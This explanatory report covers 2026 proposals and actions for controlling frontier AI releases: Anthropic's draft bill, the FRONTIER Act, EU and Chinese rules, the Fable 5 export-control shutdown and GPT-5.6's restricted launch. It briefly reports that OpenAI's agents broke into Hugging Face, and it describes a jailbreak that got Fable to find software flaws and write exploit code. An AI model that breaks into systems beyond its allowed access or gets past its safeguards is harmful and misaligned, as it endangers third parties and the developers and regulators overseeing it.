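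Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a critique of it. An agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, officials could not act on their own assessment of the risk, which would protect companies from political abuse but leave the agency dependent on the evaluator. Civil society groups would contribute to a yearly review of which companies the law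 covers, but would have no formal part in decisions about individual models.

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

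As reported, this test specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely. A judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as an "imminent" risk. The aviation standard is much clearer because it gives regulators a probability.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the bill. Cimino said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. He also pointed out that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He also objects that the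 break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the bill's damage threshold.

The bill's effect on other government powers is unclear. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other department from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would not replace national security powers or export controls. The public could not check the wording before the leak, because Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices.

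Amodei has since asked for more. In September he called for evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards among democratic countries and an attempt at global coordination, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives its five principles:

1. Developers assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
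2. Government agencies or licensed private bodies test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds that a developer may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

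This goes well beyond the October draft, since regulators could intervene before a dangerous model exists. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But the outline lets the agency choose the thresholds, and none of the five principles gives the public a role in that choice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but thinks a company could game the required reports. Representative Greg Casar considers the plan too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

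### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the framework must explain how they make deployment decisions. Developers with the highest revenue, above $5 billion according to PolicyRisk, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

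The government would license these verifiers, but not the models. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

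The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which does little to clarify the term. But it lets Commerce act before a court has ruled. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker, according to CNA, and this power is probably one reason. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to act on gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

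Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, have discussed a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and a government power to block certain models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A company could challenge a block in court, so it would have to sue to release a blocked model, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to sue to stop a release.

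| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Developers, with licensed verifiers checking the largest | Agencies or licensed private bodies |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody outside the company | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary | A regulator |
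| Reason for stopping it | None | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk |
| Must the developer wait for approval? | No, only for a test or a missed deadline | No | No | Not clear |
| The public's part | Reading the findings | Reading the reports | Reading safety frameworks; commenting on Commerce's rules | None in the five principles |

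Members of the public had more influence over how Congress wrote the FRONTIER Act than the Act itself would give them. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft in June, and Fathom says they adopted substantial improvements suggested by people in the field. Those people were mostly organised experts, but the process was still more open than in the Senate, where negotiators had published no text for anyone to criticise.

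None of these bills has become law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), but in November Cruz still hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risks in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

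Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone votes, overriding a presidential veto will take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. A licensing law therefore needs either his signature or a good deal of Republican support.

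### Would large companies capture the licence?

The companies that would need a licence have written some of the most detailed proposals, and Amodei says Anthropic intends to back its own with substantial funding. These companies have an interest in rules that they can already meet but newcomers can't. If an evaluation costs $10 million a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The proposals may still be sound, since developers know the technology and Anthropic is asking for limits on itself.

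The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies, as Anthropic's thresholds do. Khan describes the requirements as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. The exemption also weakens safety, because a laboratory that spends $800 million a year on research and earns little would fall outside Anthropic's framework, however dangerous its model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

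Companies could also capture the evaluators. An evaluator that relies on a developer's fees has reason to be lenient, and developers can look for the most lenient one. In June Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. The October draft let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and Cimino said the company was still working on how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

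Khan suggests that it would be simpler for the government to do the evaluations itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. It would still have to recruit people from those developers, which creates its own conflicts of interest, and it would need rules about when they may return. Government evaluation would also give officials more power, which matters to anyone who fears political abuse.

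### Delay, and tests that can't support a pass mark

A ten-month review, normal for a drug, could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. A law could reduce the delay by letting the regulator approve a class of models or a developer's procedures, and by requiring a new review only when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's blueprint includes such thresholds. They save time on routine updates, but they can be dangerous if the regulator treats a significant change as routine, as happened with the 737 MAX.

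A more serious objection to a licence is that the tests are weak. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a developer could lose control of a model, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. There is no agreed method even for testing whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks. The aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours is based on decades of data about parts and accidents, and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

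The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require only evidence of a flagrant danger before the government may act, and even a weak test can detect one. Policy Gradients sees it as an advantage of the FRONTIER Act that Commerce would intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. This makes wrongful blocks rare, but it leaves the public exposed to the 35 unresolved models in the earlier example. A full licence would hold back all 35, though most might be harmless. The case for a full licence is therefore strongest for the few kinds of model whose failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, and it will get stronger as tests improve.

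### Rivals abroad and open weights

A US licence can cover any company, US or foreign, that offers a model in the United States, but it can't stop a company in China from training a better model. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* treated the same proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

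Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on exporting chips to China and limits on its remote use of data centres. He also thinks the American lead is long enough to allow for reasonable precautions. That depends on how long the precautions take. A country that is six months ahead would still lead after a 60-day review, but could fall behind during a year-long one. Finishing first also doesn't benefit a country if its model escapes control.

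Open-weight models are harder to license because the authority can't usefully withdraw its approval once the weights are published. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents would also miss most problems with open models. A law could require a period of hosted use before the weights are published and set a stricter standard for publishing them. Americans could still download foreign weights unless the government also restricted the sites that offer them.

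### Is a licence to publish a model censorship?

The First Amendment protects speech from government control, and US courts are especially hostile to laws that make people ask permission before they publish. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for proper review by a court.

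The decision is a weaker precedent than people often suppose, because the court withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, and a lower court dismissed the case in 2003. The decision's reasoning also applies less well to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer reads to learn an idea. A court might treat a hosted model as a service that the government may regulate for safety. But many models exist mainly to produce text, so a licence that depended on the opinions in that text would probably be unconstitutional.

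Bernstein's case still shows what would make a licence easier to defend. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) makes a similar list for the government's current model reviews, including published thresholds, time limits and clear accountability. She points out that export rules have long published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. An AI licence could also publish its thresholds without revealing how the government tests models against them.

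The law on free speech may also affect who has to go to court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must promptly seek a judge's approval and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill works similarly, while Mowshowitz wants the government to stop a dangerous model before a court rules. Anthropic's June framework includes a possible compromise for emergencies, in which an order takes effect immediately but lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

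## Which governments can stop a release today, and how have they used that power?

The European Union and China both have laws that let officials keep an AI model off the market. The United States has no such law, but in 2026 its government delayed or restricted several releases, usually by asking and once by using export controls.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has set rules for developers of general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer can release the model without permission, but has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

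The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and ask the developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

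A recall would work only for a hosted model. The Commission's power also applies only in the EU, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

The public has a small part in enforcing the EU AI Act. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a risk. Ordinary people had some influence through the elected parliament that helped write the Act, but nobody represents them when the Commission decides about a particular model.

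European authorities can also use older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published its order and, in April, a list of the changes it wanted, such as a clearer privacy notice and a plan for checking users' ages. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service on 28 April.

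### China

China's system is the closest to a licence. Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, once it had approval. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

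A 2024 technical standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. The list of unacceptable content begins with anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Because the tests mostly concern what a model writes, a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking a hospital's computers.

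A company doesn't have to register a model that it uses only internally or offers only abroad.

The regulator consulted the public about these rules, publishing a draft in April 2023 and taking comments for a month. The final version was looser. For example, the draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while under the final rules they only have to improve its accuracy. The regulator also publishes lists of registered services, and users can report a service that breaks the rules. But Chinese citizens have no free election in which to replace the people who set the standard.

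### California, New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion.

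New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing it. The final law leaves out the ban, follows California's approach, and takes effect in January 2027.

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. Transparency also lets anyone compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and Californians can report safety incidents to the state themselves. But residents who read a worrying report have no way to stop the release.

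| | What a developer must do before release | Can officials stop a release? | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks | Yes, mainly once the model is on the market | Elects the parliament; reads training-data summaries |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes, before a public launch in China | Comments on draft rules; reports bad content |
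| California, New York, Illinois | Publish a safety framework and other disclosures | No | Reads the disclosures; in California, can report incidents |
| US federal government | Nothing, by law | In practice yes, as it showed in June 2026 | None in particular decisions |

### The White House refuses a wider release

At the start of 2026 the US government only advised on releases. CAISI, the federal testing body, examined models under voluntary agreements. By May it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, but its findings had not yet affected any release.

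That spring, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to its Glasswing partners in April. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied. Mowshowitz doubted that officials had the legal power to refuse, but thought it would have been unwise for Anthropic to test this. The European Union had been pressing for access for its most important companies, and Anthropic had wanted to agree. Mowshowitz didn't know the White House's motive, but speculated that it might have feared a leak, wanted to punish the Europeans or preferred European systems to stay easy to break into.

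Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, so the refusal only delayed it. The delay still affected defenders outside the United States, who could not vote for the officials responsible and had no published decision to contest.

### Executive Order 14409

On the same day, President Trump signed an order setting up a review process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Disputes within the administration about how strict to make it had held the order up for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the process:

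1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

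All of this is voluntary for developers. The White House states in the order that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The president probably couldn't have required one alone. Just Security explains that he would have needed an existing law that allowed licensing, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have quickly blocked a licence requirement without either.

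The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long access can be restricted to those partners. The order also leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls.

Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems and to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing left out small organisations like these.

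### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, the model in the earlier dispute. An official later said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to hold back the new models, according to an Axios report quoted by Transformer.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

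Commerce gave no specific reason in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The official quoted by Transformer said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

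Anthropic obeyed but argued that the finding didn't justify a recall. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that the method unlocked only a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

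Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong. When Anthropic made its first statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on the company's account.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

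Besides the repair, Anthropic agreed to give the government expanded early access to the most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to government evaluators, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation and most seem sensible, but Anthropic made them while negotiating to get its main product back.

### Is using a model an export?

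The legal basis for the shutdown was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. One of the provisions Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce didn't say which military use it was concerned about.

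Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules cover the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The government has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

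Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule on them. Officials in this administration or a later one could therefore impose such controls again without knowing whether they are lawful.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

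Before the Fable dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's own results give this some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that on one test of exploiting software flaws, the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. The OpenAI model didn't produce a complete working attack in tests on two web browsers, and OpenAI judged it below its "Critical" threshold. But only two months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview unsafe to release to the public, so the government had reason to look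 closely at a model of similar ability.

The launch on 26 June reached about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of them, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating. OpenAI added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. It agreed to the restriction because it saw this as the quickest way to a general release.

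CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. It became available to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

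Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had approved releases. When the export controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). About a week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received any approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

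OpenAI could formally have refused the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a rival lose its best models for ignoring a similar one.

### A secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. It briefed selected companies on 4 August. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but they weren't allowed to scan or photograph the final text at the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that they were essentially working from memory.

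Some of the framework's contents leaked. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models. From a safety point of view this is backwards, since an open release cannot be reversed. The administration may have had practical reasons, because a voluntary scheme works only on companies that want something from the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies cooperate to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

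On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from 28 organisations asking Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to Public Citizen, on the left. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to know the standards and how the process works. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

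Secrecy may weaken the scheme. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was keeping the framework private. As of 13 October, it had not published the text, according to Conner.

According to Axios's sources, the framework also had no process for telling the public about incidents that happen before a model's release, even though OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. In October federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. These include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By then the testing centre CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

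### The autumn accord

On 29 September Trump signed a public accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord.

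The companies met officials on 3 December to discuss progress. CNA (2026) reports the dates they agreed on:

| Deadline | What the companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

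Anyone can read the accord, unlike the August framework, and its deadlines make it possible to see whether a company is late. It also covers training. But NEPM points out that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

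### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposed five questions for judging the federal review process. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all of them.

| Question | What De Mooy would accept | The US process in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of capability and a published standard of evidence | A classified test, with the decision left to the NSA's director |
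| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no stated limit after that |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Officials and the developer choose; no published criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | Written reasons, and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal in the order; a company can try suing |
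| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | Mostly what companies and journalists reveal |

Speed was the process's strongest point. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in its restricted stage, and both disputes ended within three weeks, much faster than a drug review. But they were short because officials chose to finish quickly. A developer whose model officials disliked would have no set release date. De Mooy suggests requiring the government to name the law it is using and give its reasons if it wants to extend a restriction beyond the maximum period.

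In August, about 100 organisations were on the approved list for early access, by De Mooy's count. A security company on the list can sell services that its competitors can't, while researchers and small firms have no standing to ask why they aren't on it. When Anthropic chose the partners by itself, it at least explained its main criterion.

The lack of an appeal is the most serious failing. Anthropic had plausible legal arguments but preferred to negotiate, probably because a lawsuit would have kept its models offline for longer and antagonized a government it has to deal with on every future release. A right to appeal is of little use if appealing does the developer more harm than giving in. A quick hearing before a separate authority would help, especially if the developer received written reasons first.

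De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She argues that officials should keep specific technical findings secret but tell the public that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. If officials fail to report, she wants Congress or an inspector general to hear about it. If they keep failing, she wants the whole process to lapse unless Congress renews it.

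The EU does better on most of these questions. Its threshold is public, and a developer can go to court. The Act sets no deadline for an investigation, but this matters less because the developer can normally keep selling the model while the Commission investigates.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration had serious reasons to act quickly. If someone could get past Fable's safeguards three days after release, officials could reasonably worry that a worse method would follow, and an attacker might need only days to use it. A process with public notice and a hearing would have left the model online throughout.

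Even a small reduction in risk could have justified the shutdown. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that it cost users $50 million a day, or $950 million over 19 days, and that a major cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of such an attack by about one percentage point. Officials with secret intelligence might have had good reason to believe it would.

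They might also have had reasons to stay silent. A public explanation could have helped attackers repeat the jailbreak or learn which government systems were weak. Publishing the NSA's tests could help a developer train a model that passes them without being any safer. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle.

Anthropic's tests are the best evidence against the shutdown. If a Chinese model could already do the same things, taking Fable offline didn't keep this ability from foreign attackers. The shutdown could still have protected against stronger abilities that nobody had yet unlocked, but the government hasn't publicly made that argument in any detail.

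The security case covers the government's secrecy about test methods and unrepaired flaws, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who qualifies as a trusted partner or how long a review may last. The need for silence about the jailbreak was also temporary, since Anthropic published a general account of it on the day the controls ended.

### Does a government veto give the public a say?

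One could argue that it does. Americans elected the president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Large majorities also want safety rules even if the rules slow AI down, so what the government did in June may have been roughly what the public wanted.

But people can like a decision without having influenced it. Arnstein's ladder suggests testing for influence by whether participants could have obtained a result the organiser disliked, and this test applies to governments as well as companies. If most Americans had thought the Fable shutdown was a mistake, or that officials should have stopped GPT-5.6 altogether, they would have had no published standard to change and no stated reasons to dispute. They could vote in November, but without seeing the framework, and on a ballot that covered every other issue too.

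A government's power to stop a release gives the public influence when officials apply rules that people can read and change, explain each decision, and answer to somebody who can overturn it. Italy's order against ChatGPT came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The authority applied a published law passed by elected legislators, said publicly what OpenAI had to fix, and could have been challenged in court. Chinese officials also apply published rules, but the public can't remove the people who write them, and one purpose of the rules is to protect the government from criticism. California has public rules and elected officials, but no power to stop a release.

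The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Some people therefore saw the export controls that led to the Fable shutdown as another punishment. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against this, since OpenAI was on better terms with the government and also had to wait. But OpenAI never lost a product that people were already using, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. The public could have judged the motive better if the government had published its reasons and a court could have checked them.

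In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner warns that under a secret process, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that nobody outside the process would know if it had.

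Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits would apply whatever law the government relied on, so officials couldn't avoid them by calling a restriction an export control.

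## What can employees, users, investors and courts achieve?

No procedure gave the companies' employees or customers a say when the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and none does when a company decides on a release by itself. But a developer needs skilled staff, paying users, investors' money and sites for its data centres. People who can withhold one of these, or credibly threaten to, may influence the company without any formal right to be heard. The company also has to obey court orders.

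### Employees who refuse, resign or speak out

AI researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace and know things that outsiders don't. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that rule in February 2025.

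OpenAI's employees showed much more power in November 2023, but used it on behalf of management. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want him back. Staff can be a useful check on a company, but they don't represent the public.

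Employees can also speak out, if their contracts allow it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Within a week OpenAI said it would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise. California's frontier AI law now protects staff who assess safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger.

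### The letter and resignations of 2026

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of rival frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains, they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. This let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

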